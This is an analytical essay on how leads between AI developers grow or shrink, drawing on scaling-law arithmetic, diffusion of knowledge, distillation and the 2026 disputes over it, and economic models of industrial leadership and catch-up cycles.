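The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably one of the unbounded measures. Fogelson and colleagues note that it rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If that continues, a developer whose compute grows faster than its rival's will extend its lead on the index, however steeply the returns to compute diminish when measured by loss.

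### What happens when growth slows

Both results assume the follower's effective compute keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework applies only if shared progress doesn't stop altogether. The arithmetic below is new and uses only the two papers' formulas.

If hardware and algorithms stop improving, a follower with a fixed budget stays at an effective compute of C₀ and a reducible loss of 0.85 nats. A leader that keeps increasing its spending drives its own reducible loss towards zero, so the gap grows towards 0.85 nats. The gap doesn't close on a bounded measure either, because the follower is no longer moving towards the ceiling. If the leader also stops increasing its spending, the gap stays the same.

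A partial slowdown is more likely. If algorithms stop improving but hardware keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, the loss gap peaks after about eight years instead of 3.3. This complicates the idea that exhausting a paradigm closes leads, because an exhausted paradigm may be one in which algorithms have stopped improving. Better algorithms supply three quarters of the fixed-budget follower's growth on a logarithmic scale, so without them the follower loses most of its growth, unless it can still adopt older methods that the leader had kept secret.

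The leader may also stop increasing its spending relative to the follower's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that companies may cut back if revenue disappoints, because the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Gundlach and colleagues tested a leader whose spending growth slows or stops after five years, and found that this hardly changes the loss gap. They didn't test how it affects the time lag.

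Suppose the leader always has ten times the follower's compute. While both sides' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the follower's takes ln 10 / ln 14 years, or about 10 months, to grow tenfold. If both stop raising their spending and only the shared 3.92-fold annual growth remains, the same increase takes ln 10 / ln 3.92 years, or about 20 months.

| Yearly growth in both sides' effective compute | Time lag with a tenfold compute ratio | Gap on a measure that follows log C | Yearly fall in the loss gap |
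|---|---|---|---|
| 14-fold | About 10 months | Constant | 34% |
| 3.92-fold | About 20 months | Constant, at the same level | 19% |
| None | Grows by a month every month | Constant, at the same level | 0% |

The lag doubles gradually, over 20 months. If the Epoch index's rise of 14 points a year came entirely from 14-fold growth in effective compute, a tenfold ratio would be worth about 12 points both before and after the slowdown. That conversion is crude because new training methods also contributed to the rise. But the direction of each column is reliable within the model, where the same compute advantage corresponds to a longer lag, the same gap in index points and a steadily smaller gap in loss when spending levels off.

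The ratio itself may change, because developers choose what to spend. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as dividing their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to win the most head-to-head comparisons. It shows that diminishing returns can crowd developers together at the top. In LM Arena leaderboard data, it finds that the frontier has become more crowded and that developers improve most in the categories where they are behind, though they keep their particular strengths. Arena ratings have no formal ceiling, so they are better evidence of convergence than percentage scores. They may still have a ceiling in practice, because users have no reason to prefer the stronger model on questions that both answer well.

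### Whether everyone gets the same progress

The 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms is the least certain of the growth factors, and the follower depends on it most. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, a gain of somewhat more than threefold a year, which is close to the model's figure. But they also find that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, mostly in smaller models, so part of the progress is private.

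Small developers may also gain less from public progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, and found that most of these innovations improve efficiency less than twofold. Two changes helped more at larger scales: the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains, measured in logarithms. The total gain from algorithms may be only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations, compared with more than 3,000-fold at the 2023 scale. The extrapolation goes far beyond the largest model they trained, which had 29 million parameters. If it is right, a follower with little compute progresses more slowly than the model assumes, and its lag grows faster.

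MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points the other way, estimating that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. With 16 in place of 2.8, the loss gap would peak after about 1.7 years. The estimate covers everything that reduces the compute needed to catch up, possibly including distillation, so it doesn't measure how fast the leader's own methods improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing the assumptions behind such estimates can shift some of them almost tenfold, and that much of the supposed progress in algorithms may come from better data.

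### Training on more than human text

The most doubtful assumption is that every model learns from the same fixed body of human text. The floor L₀ exists only because of this assumption, since human text contains a limited amount to predict. As models improve, the skills left to learn become rarer, but even a small remaining difference in loss can hide an important one. For example, few tokens depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn arithmetic to predict them.

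Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at problems instead of fixed text, and developers can replace the problems when they become too easy. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their theoretical model applies to this kind of training, because what an AI model learns then matters as well as how well it learns.

With a fixed set of problems, reinforcement learning does appear to have diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on such training, mostly on mathematics problems. They describe the share of held-out problems solved with an S-curve:

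pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the compute at which training has produced half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well.

But developers can have different ceilings. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. The proof that bounded measures converge assumes that both developers are on the same curve, with the same ceiling. If only the leader knows to use higher precision, the follower ends up 9 points behind however much compute it buys, unless it learns to do the same.

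It is also hard to predict whether gains from more compute will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) fitted two laws to its training runs, an S-curve in log-compute and a straight line in log-compute that never levels off. Over the fitted range, the two were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Fogelson and colleagues' results imply that a gap eventually closes under the S-curve but keeps widening under the straight line, and ordinary training data can't yet show which law applies.

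A pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, so on any fixed set of problems it must eventually follow the S-curve rather than a straight line. The lead then depends on who can supply harder problems and reliable ways of grading the answers. Compute helps with both, because a developer can use it to generate and check new tasks. But the scaling law for text doesn't describe either one, and the 3.3-year peak shouldn't be applied to models whose recent gains come mostly from reinforcement learning.

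## How followers copy leaders

In the scaling model of Gundlach and colleagues, the follower gets every algorithmic improvement on the same day as the leader. Real followers get some improvements late and others never. The delay depends on how knowledge leaves the leader's laboratory and how much a rival must spend to use it. Economists use the term "spillover" for knowledge that rivals get without paying the full cost of discovering it.

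### How knowledge gets out

Followers learn some of what leaders know from published research. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* tracks citations to scientific papers and finds that science usually takes 3.3 years to spread between firms, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. AI ideas spread faster, but closed developers no longer publish even the size of their models, so rivals can't learn how to build them from publications alone.

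Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and researchers at different companies gossip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which analyzes whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay competitive, mentions researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral.

Sometimes knowing that an advance is possible is enough for a rival to reproduce it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners achieved soon after Roger Bannister ran the first in 1954. A laboratory that has seen a competitor's reasoning model knows the approach is not a dead end, so it can commit far more effort to it. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

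Public hints can then shorten the search. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how well predictions match real shapes, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. The team had come close but was still about ten points behind when DeepMind published its full method, on the same day as the team's own paper.

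### What copying costs

The most careful measurements of imitation come from older industries. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. These figures cover the whole project, from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing, so imitators may spend most of the money on work other than learning the innovator's secret.

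The cost of copying varied widely around these averages. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that for about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as inventing. For about one product in seven, copying cost no less than inventing. In many of those cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator know-how that rivals could not get from a patent.

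Patents gave less protection than people usually think. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11 percent. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products cheaper to copy, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

In data from 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

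The 70 percent figure refers to the length of the imitator's project, which can be much longer than the lag between the two products. Suppose an innovation takes 36 months and a rival hears of the project after 15. At 70 percent, the copy takes about 25 months, so it reaches the market in month 40, four months after the original. The same thing can happen in AI when rivals learn of a method while the leader is still testing its model.

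### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. If copying an advance costs 65 percent as much as making it, a follower with a tenth of the leader's research budget can copy only about 15 percent of the leader's advances. Yet some followers are only months behind. Either copying is much cheaper in AI than in the industries Mansfield studied, or many of the advances that followers miss don't matter much.

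Epoch AI considers whether such a follower could catch up by inventing faster, replicating the leader's methods, or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold.

Epoch AI concludes that companies with more compute probably invent faster, and points out that the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Finding out whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and developers spend most of their compute on experiments. Leaders can also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. A shortage of compute does encourage invention, though. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that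 needs less memory and a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs less compute. Small developers also lose less money when a risky training run fails.

A follower that copies a leader avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, but it still has to train the model. If a training run takes three months, a follower that understood a new method perfectly on release day would be at least three months behind, and the leader would have kept working in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which is good evidence that they can't simply copy the leader's method, but some of those experiments may be attempts at something new.

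Leaders also copy others. They read academic papers, hire people from smaller laboratories and can study any open-weight model in detail. Open-weight developers reveal more about their models than closed ones do, so followers may share more through released models than leaders do. Epoch AI doubts that replication gives followers anything close to a tenfold advantage.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

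Distillation is more likely to favour the follower, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In the stricter, original sense of distillation, the smaller model learns from the probabilities the larger one assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities.

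DeepSeek provided a test when it distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI gives the models' scores on AIME (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH (generally easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
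|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored within ten points of R1 on every test. The smallest, with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, solved 84 percent of the MATH problems but scored only slightly more than a third as high as R1 on AIME. MATH understates how much the smallest model failed to learn, because R1 was close to the maximum on that test, which left little room for a difference to show.

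The savings in compute vary just as much. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute to reach the same scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch AI therefore looks for cases where a model kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. In another example, human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though GPT-5-mini does much worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

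From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. That could still shorten the lag considerably. If the factor were four, a tenfold compute gap would effectively shrink to 2.5-fold. At the growth rates used earlier, that would cut the lag from about ten months to four, or from about 20 months to eight once spending levels off.

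These figures overstate the benefits of distillation by treating it as a general gain in efficiency. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert describes the benefits as "very jagged", meaning very large for some skills, especially where a laboratory has no training process of its own, and small for others. Much of what people call distillation is fairly mundane, such as using a strong model to clean up existing data. A model can't learn to solve a wide range of problems from a teacher's answers alone. It also needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so the follower must still build the training tasks and pay for the runs.

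Chinese and open-weight developers will therefore probably still depend on how much compute they can get. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same so far, and that this is why the capability gap has too. It doesn't expect the Chinese gap to narrow much within two or three years, because American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips and Chinese factories can't quickly replace them. After that, smuggling, rented computers and better Chinese chips make the forecast much less certain.

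### The distillation disputes of 2026

American companies object to distillation when competitors do it without permission. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It also acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate method that developers use on their own models. This kind of copying can happen quickly. When Anthropic released a new model, one of the three companies moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*.

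The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day. Alibaba's alleged total alone is about nine times the February total.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of how they develop models. It states this firmly, but some of its details are hard to reconcile. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. (GPT-5 might have contributed to later versions of V3.) A company can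 also distill on a large scale and still do a good deal of original research. MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that distillation is an important supplement to their own research and not a substitute for it.

Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models. Martindale also notes that developers can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop than direct extraction.

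Technical defences have made more visible progress. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Most of the effort goes into protecting the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Xu Chao (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes Anthropic's own test of how much this reasoning helps distillers. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

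A cut of 90 to 99 percent may still leave enough to be useful. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion:

| Tokens collected before the defences | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a 99% cut |
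|---|---|---|
| 100 billion (MiniMax) | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| 1.5 trillion (Alibaba) | 150 billion | 15 billion |

Only one of the four results is below 4 billion. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's percentages refer to reasoning tokens, and a follower that wants broad abilities needs more data than DeepSeek used. But a very determined distiller could probably collect a useful amount of data, and losing detailed reasoning may hurt it more than collecting less data.

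The defences are also expensive. Xu reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid use and gave up meaningful revenue. A company gains little from this expense if distillers switch to another company's less protected model. Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher who studies AI policy, called distillation "an unavoidable problem" in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. A developer can avoid it by keeping a model to itself or to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but it earns much less from that model.

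It is too early to see an effect of the defences on the lag. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service eleven days after Anthropic's October announcement, so it probably collected much of the model's training data before the defences were fully in place. Models that followers train mostly on data collected later will be a better test.

### What happens when the leader has fewer secrets

Suppose the leader makes d private advances a month and each one leaks to rivals after an average of six months. At any time, the leader then has a lead of 6d advances, or 24 if it makes four a month.

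Now suppose the paradigm runs short of ideas and the leader makes only two advances a month. Its stock of secrets falls to 12 as the older ones leak. If every advance adds the same number of points to an index, the score gap halves while the time lag stays at six months, as it did earlier for the follower that copied every advance six months late. The result is the same if the leader still makes four advances a month but each is worth half as much.

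The lag disappears only if the leader stops making advances entirely. The follower then catches up once the last secret has leaked and it has trained a model that uses that secret.

Tighter secrecy has the opposite effect. If better defences doubled the leak time to 12 months just as d fell from four advances a month to two, the leader would still hold 24 private advances, and the lag would double. A leader that is running out of ideas can therefore keep its score gap for a while by guarding the remaining ones more closely. Training time adds to the lag. If advances take six months to leak and the follower needs three months to train on them, the follower is nine months behind, and even instant leaks would leave it three months behind.

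The model's weakest assumption is that the leak time doesn't change when ideas become scarce. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) gives a reason to expect a change. In its model of economic growth, countries that are behind catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range. Copying tends to become more expensive as fewer ideas remain to be copied, so a follower's growth slows as it approaches the leader.

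The same idea can be added to the leak model. Let U be the number of uncopied advances, and suppose that a follower with a fixed monthly budget B pays k / U^s to copy each one, where k and s are constants. It then copies B × U^s / k advances a month. The stock stops changing when this equals d, so

U = (d × k / B)^(1/s)

and the average time lag is U / d. The value of s sets how sharply copying costs rise as uncopied ideas run out. If the leader starts with 24 private advances and a six-month lag, halving d from four to two has these effects:

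| Cost of copying each advance when the uncopied stock halves | Private advances after the slowdown | Time lag after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 41% (s = 0.5) | 6 | 3 months |
| Doubles (s = 1) | 12 | 6 months |
| Quadruples (s = 2) | 17 | 8.5 months |

The simple leak model is the middle row. The stock of secrets shrinks in every row, but the lag in months can fall, stay the same or rise. The rise is limited because a follower can do its own research if copying is more expensive than inventing.

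Which row fits AI probably depends on how followers copy. Distillation transfers a model's behaviour without requiring the follower to identify each of the leader's methods, so its cost should depend relatively little on how many secrets remain. This is closest to the top row, where a slowdown shortens the lag. Reconstruction is probably closer to the bottom row, because rivals copy the easy ideas first and are left with the kind of know-how that made one in seven of Mansfield's products as expensive to copy as to invent. If defences against distillation hold, followers will have to rely more on reconstruction, and a shortage of new ideas would then be less likely to shorten the lag.

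## How entry costs and new paradigms change who leads

A follower that has copied all of the leader's methods still needs equipment, experience and customers, and their cost depends on the age of the technology. Several economists conclude that followers can close a gap late in a paradigm's life, but that the leader is more likely to be overtaken when a new paradigm begins. Steven Klepper's work suggests instead that maturity favours the largest firms. These economists all measure a lead by market share, productivity or production costs, so applying their theories to AI leads measured in months or test scores takes some care.

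### When newcomers can get in

Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that newcomers face the lowest barriers at the start and end of a technology's life. Perez restated the argument in 2001 and rated newcomers' opportunities in each of four phases. Newcomers can be independent challengers, which compete directly with established firms, or partners, which supply those firms or produce under contract.

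| Phase | What firms compete on | Opening for an independent challenger | Opening for a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Quality of the product | Broad | Narrow |
| Early growth | Efficient production and access to the market | Narrow | Very narrow |
| Late growth | Market scale and power | Very narrow | Widening |
| Maturity | Low costs | Widening | Very broad |

When a product is first introduced, nobody has much experience with it, so a newcomer is not far behind. Production facilities are still fairly cheap, and an imitator can spend less on research than the original innovator did. If the product belongs to the early years of a technological revolution, newcomers may be able to get much of the necessary knowledge from universities.

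Barriers then rise as producers and their suppliers learn about the product, the process and the customers, and outsiders find that knowledge increasingly hard to get. Established firms also adopt late improvements faster than they adopted early ones, which gives latecomers less time to respond. By the time the product matures, production is so standardised and automated that it takes little know-how, and a newcomer with low costs can compete again.

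But Perez warns that a country can't catch up by using mature technologies alone. Once a technology matures, profits are small, markets have stopped growing, productivity has little room to improve, and the factories have become expensive. A mature technology is useful mainly for building skills and infrastructure that a country can use to enter a newer technology early. Perez thinks the best time to do this is the transition between two paradigms, when the old technologies are mature and the new ones are just starting.

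An exhausted AI paradigm should resemble the mature phase. More developers would know how to train a good model, and the score gap between them and the leader would narrow. All of them would be selling nearly the same product, with the leader still slightly ahead. To take the lead, a developer would need an early start on the next paradigm.

The late opening is probably narrower in AI than in the industries Perez had in mind. Latecomers in those industries have cheap labour, but a mature AI model needs mostly chips and electricity, so lower salaries probably help Chinese developers less than their shortage of advanced chips hurts them.

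Perez's technological revolutions come about every half-century, and the transition to new practices can take two or three decades. But pretraining, reasoning and agents all became important within about a decade, and each builds on the one before. In her terms, they may be successive products of a single technology that is still in one of its growth phases, when barriers to entry are highest. If so, the exhaustion of text scaling alone would do little to help newcomers enter.

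### Why maturity can favour the largest firms

The number of firms in technologically progressive industries tends to fall as those industries mature. *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) explains that this happens because a large firm gains more from the same research than a small one. *Big firms have different incentives* (Clancy) gives the example of an invention that saves a carmaker $1 per car. It is worth $10,000 to a company that expects to sell 10,000 cars and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million.

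The same arithmetic applies to running AI models. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of generating a million tokens by ten cents. A developer that serves 100 trillion tokens a month saves $10 million a month, while one that serves a trillion saves $100,000. The larger developer can therefore afford research that the smaller one can't.

Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, describe a later version of Klepper's model. In each period, a firm's average cost is

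cost = c − a × g(r)

where c is a cost that all firms share, r is the firm's research spending, g(r) is the saving that research produces, with diminishing returns, and a is how good the firm is at research. After each period, every firm can copy the best firm's improvement for free, and c falls by that amount.

A firm increases its research spending until the last dollar saves it only one dollar across everything it sells. Larger firms therefore spend more on research and, if they are equally good at it, have lower unit costs. They expand, which pushes the price down. Eventually entry becomes unprofitable, even for a newcomer that is very good at research, and then the smallest and least capable firms start to leave. Early entrants are more likely to survive because they have had longer to grow.

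In this model the follower is never more than one period behind but can still go out of business, so a three-month lag doesn't guarantee survival. If Klepper is right, a maturing AI paradigm should leave fewer developers training their own frontier models, and the survivors should put more effort into making models cheaper to run. Perez's account suggests more competitors at that stage, at least among those with low costs. The number of developers still training competitive models from scratch is therefore a better way to test the two accounts against each other than the score gap.

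Klepper's mechanism also weakens if a paradigm becomes completely exhausted. Suppose the leader's research saves 10 cents per unit in each period and the follower's saves 4, so the cost gap is 6 cents. If the same research budgets produce only half the savings, the leader saves 5 cents, the follower saves 2, and the gap falls to 3. If research produces no savings, the gap disappears, since everyone has already copied the older improvements. Large firms therefore benefit most while the paradigm is still maturing, and many small rivals may be gone by the time that advantage fades. Their exit would distort the statistics, because the average gap shrinks when the developers furthest behind drop out.

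Two features of the AI industry complicate this prediction. Some followers don't depend on selling models. Alibaba, for example, can use income from its large shopping and cloud computing businesses to fund a model that loses money. But when a developer publishes its weights, other companies can run the model and keep much of the benefit of any saving. Open-weight developers therefore have less reason to pay for research that produces such savings, which makes them more vulnerable than their technical results suggest.

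Buenstorf and Klepper extend the model to a new type of product that gradually replaces the old one. Each firm must pay a fixed cost to start making it. A firm with many customers can expect more of them to switch, so it recovers that cost more easily. Newcomers also enter if they are more optimistic about the new product than some established firms are. In the American tyre industry, a new design drew many entrants but strengthened the leading incumbents. Reasoning models and agents are probably similar, because developers sell them largely to people who already use their chatbots.

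### How a new technology can unseat a leader

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) uses a model to show how a lead can become a disadvantage when technology changes. Two countries, Britain and America, have equally large workforces and can produce both food and manufactured goods. They are equally productive at food. In manufacturing, output per worker is A(K), where K is the total amount the country has already made with that technology. Productivity rises with experience, but more and more slowly. Firms learn from one another within a country but not across the border.

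Britain starts with a large lead and makes all the manufactured goods, while America produces all the food. As Britain gains experience, its productivity lead keeps growing. If consumers spend a share μ of their income on manufactured goods, British wages are μ / (1 − μ) times American wages. If μ is 0.6, British workers earn 1.5 times as much as American workers.

Then a new technology appears. With equal experience, it is better than the old one, but nobody has any experience with it yet. Suppose that at first it is only 80 percent as productive as Britain's well-practised method. British firms have no reason to switch. An American firm pays two-thirds of the British wage, so its goods cost only 0.67 / 0.8, or about 83 percent, as much as British ones. America adopts the new technology whenever

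A₂(0) / A₁(K) > (1 − μ) / μ

where A₂(0) is the new technology's productivity without experience and A₁(K) is Britain's productivity with the old one. In the example, 0.8 is greater than 0.67.

American wages rise as soon as the country starts manufacturing, and the wage ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25, where goods from the two countries cost the same. America then learns quickly, while Britain has little left to learn about its old method. Eventually American productivity passes Britain's, and America becomes the high-wage country. Britain may overtake it in the same way when the next technology arrives.

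British firms may foresee this and still not switch. A firm that adopted the new technology early would bear the initial loss, while its domestic competitors would benefit from what it learned, so each firm does better by waiting. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could solve this by paying firms to switch sooner.

Exhaustion of the old technology matters in this model because it slows the leader, Britain. If that technology were still improving rapidly, America might never overtake Britain. But exhaustion alone is not enough, because America doesn't start to catch up until it has a new technology to adopt.

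Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for leapfrogging, and recent AI paradigms meet only one of them clearly:

| Condition | Recent AI paradigms |
|---|---|
| The challenger has much lower wages | Partly true of China, but compute matters more than wages |
| Experienced producers find the new technology worse at first | Mostly false: reasoning models were slower and cost more to run, but were better at hard problems from the start |
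| Experience with the old technology is of little use | False: developers build reasoning models from pretrained ones |
| The new technology eventually becomes much better | True |

The most important difference is probably how much old experience helps with the new technology. In Ge and colleagues' formula, reasoning multiplies the ability of the base model. If the leader's base model is 20 percent better and both developers do equally well at reasoning, the leader's time horizon is 20 percent longer, so the follower needs a 20 percent larger reasoning factor to catch up. In Brezis and colleagues' model, by contrast, both countries would start the new technology from zero.

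Their model also fits countries better than companies. OpenAI keeps much of what it learns, so it can accept a temporary loss on a new method and collect the benefits later. Employees move between American laboratories and share ideas, so the knowledge is partly national, but a few large companies can plan ahead in a way that the model's many small firms can't.

Companies may hesitate for a different reason. A dominant firm already earns money from its existing product, so a replacement adds less to its profit than it would to a newcomer's. Economists call this the replacement effect. Brezis and colleagues cite work showing that a monopolist will still innovate first if the results of research are certain, but may try less hard than its rivals if the results are uncertain. In the model in *Leadership Cycles* (Denicolò and Zanchettin, 2010), new leaders do much of the research at first and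 widen their lead. After repeated successes they invest less, eventually stop investing, and lose the lead to a newcomer. AI leaders have stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, so they have had little time to reach that stage.

### The catch-up cycle

*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) treats wages and experience as only part of the explanation. It defines leadership as domination of the world market, judged by market shares and the opinions of industry experts, so a developer that tops a test index for a few weeks would not count as a leader.

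Their cycle has four stages. A latecomer country enters an industry, usually helped by low costs. It catches up gradually as its firms invest and learn, often by following the leader's path at lower cost. Some latecomers then take the lead. They later fall behind when another country overtakes them in the same way.

Low costs and patient learning can get a country through the first two stages, but forging ahead usually requires what Lee and Malerba call a window of opportunity. A technological window opens when a new technology makes some of the leader's skills less valuable. A demand window can come from a new group of customers, a boom in the latecomer's home market or an economic downturn. An institutional window opens when governments change the rules, for example by subsidising domestic firms or restricting foreign ones.

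A window of opportunity helps only latecomers that are ready for it. Lee and Malerba find that successful latecomers had already built advanced skills and had support from universities, suppliers and sources of finance. Some skipped a stage of the leader's development, while others took a different technical path.

The outcome also depends on how the leader responds to a new technology. The incumbent's trap is an established firm's tendency to stay with the technology it does best. This can be a reasonable choice at the time, because new technologies are often more expensive and less reliable at first. Lee and Malerba acknowledge that it is hard to tell a mistake from a sensible decision that turned out badly. The trap is therefore more useful for explaining the past than for predicting which of today's leaders will fall.

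Leaders often keep their lead when the new technology builds on what they already know. Japan's camera makers, for example, stayed ahead when cameras became digital, because much of the older design carried over. A leader that develops the next technology itself also has a good chance of staying ahead.

Lee and Malerba describe four variants of the standard cycle. In a companion paper, Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017), in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership*, reproduce all of them in a computer simulation. "History-friendly" means that they designed the simulation around real cases, in this instance mobile phones and semiconductors. With the basic settings, the lead changes hands twice. Different settings produce the variants:

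| Outcome | What produces it in the simulation | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cycle, with a new leader | A disruptive technology, a leader stuck with the old one, and latecomers that adopt quickly | A training method for which the leader's data and know-how are of little use |
| Aborted catch-up | A technological change too small to give latecomers momentum | A follower comes close after one advance and then slips back |
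| Persistent leadership | A leader that responds promptly | One company introduces or quickly copies every new paradigm |
| Coexistence | Smaller technological changes and decreasing returns to investment | Several developers stay within a few points of each other |
| Return of the old leader | More capable firms and stronger national support in the former leader's country | A former leader regains first place in a later paradigm |

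Coexistence is the outcome that best matches an exhausted paradigm, because decreasing returns are one form of exhaustion. Landini and colleagues also find that a new technology is more likely to change the leader when investment in technology has increasing returns. If a paradigm is exhausted and no new one appears, developers should therefore crowd together at the top while the leader stays the same. The three American companies that were within 3 points of each other on Epoch AI's index in October 2026 fit that description, but they are weak evidence for it because rapid copying could produce the same crowding in a paradigm that is still improving quickly.

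The simulation shows which conditions are enough to produce each outcome, but neither it nor the case studies can show how common those conditions are. Lee and Malerba examined six industries. In five of them a newcomer took the lead at least once, and in the sixth, wine, newcomers came to share it. They chose these industries to study changes of leadership, so the sample probably contains too few leaders that stayed in front. Malerba and Lee later stressed, in *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers* (2021), that catching up is not deterministic and that nobody can plan it in detail.

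### Whether AI leaders are likely to fall into the trap

A leading AI developer's main assets are useful in more than one paradigm. Chips that train a model on text can also train it by reinforcement learning, many of the same engineers can work on both, and money is even easier to move. So a leader gives up little when it changes direction. Epoch AI has observed that companies with plenty of compute started most of the recent paradigms, which suggests that leaders have often changed direction first.

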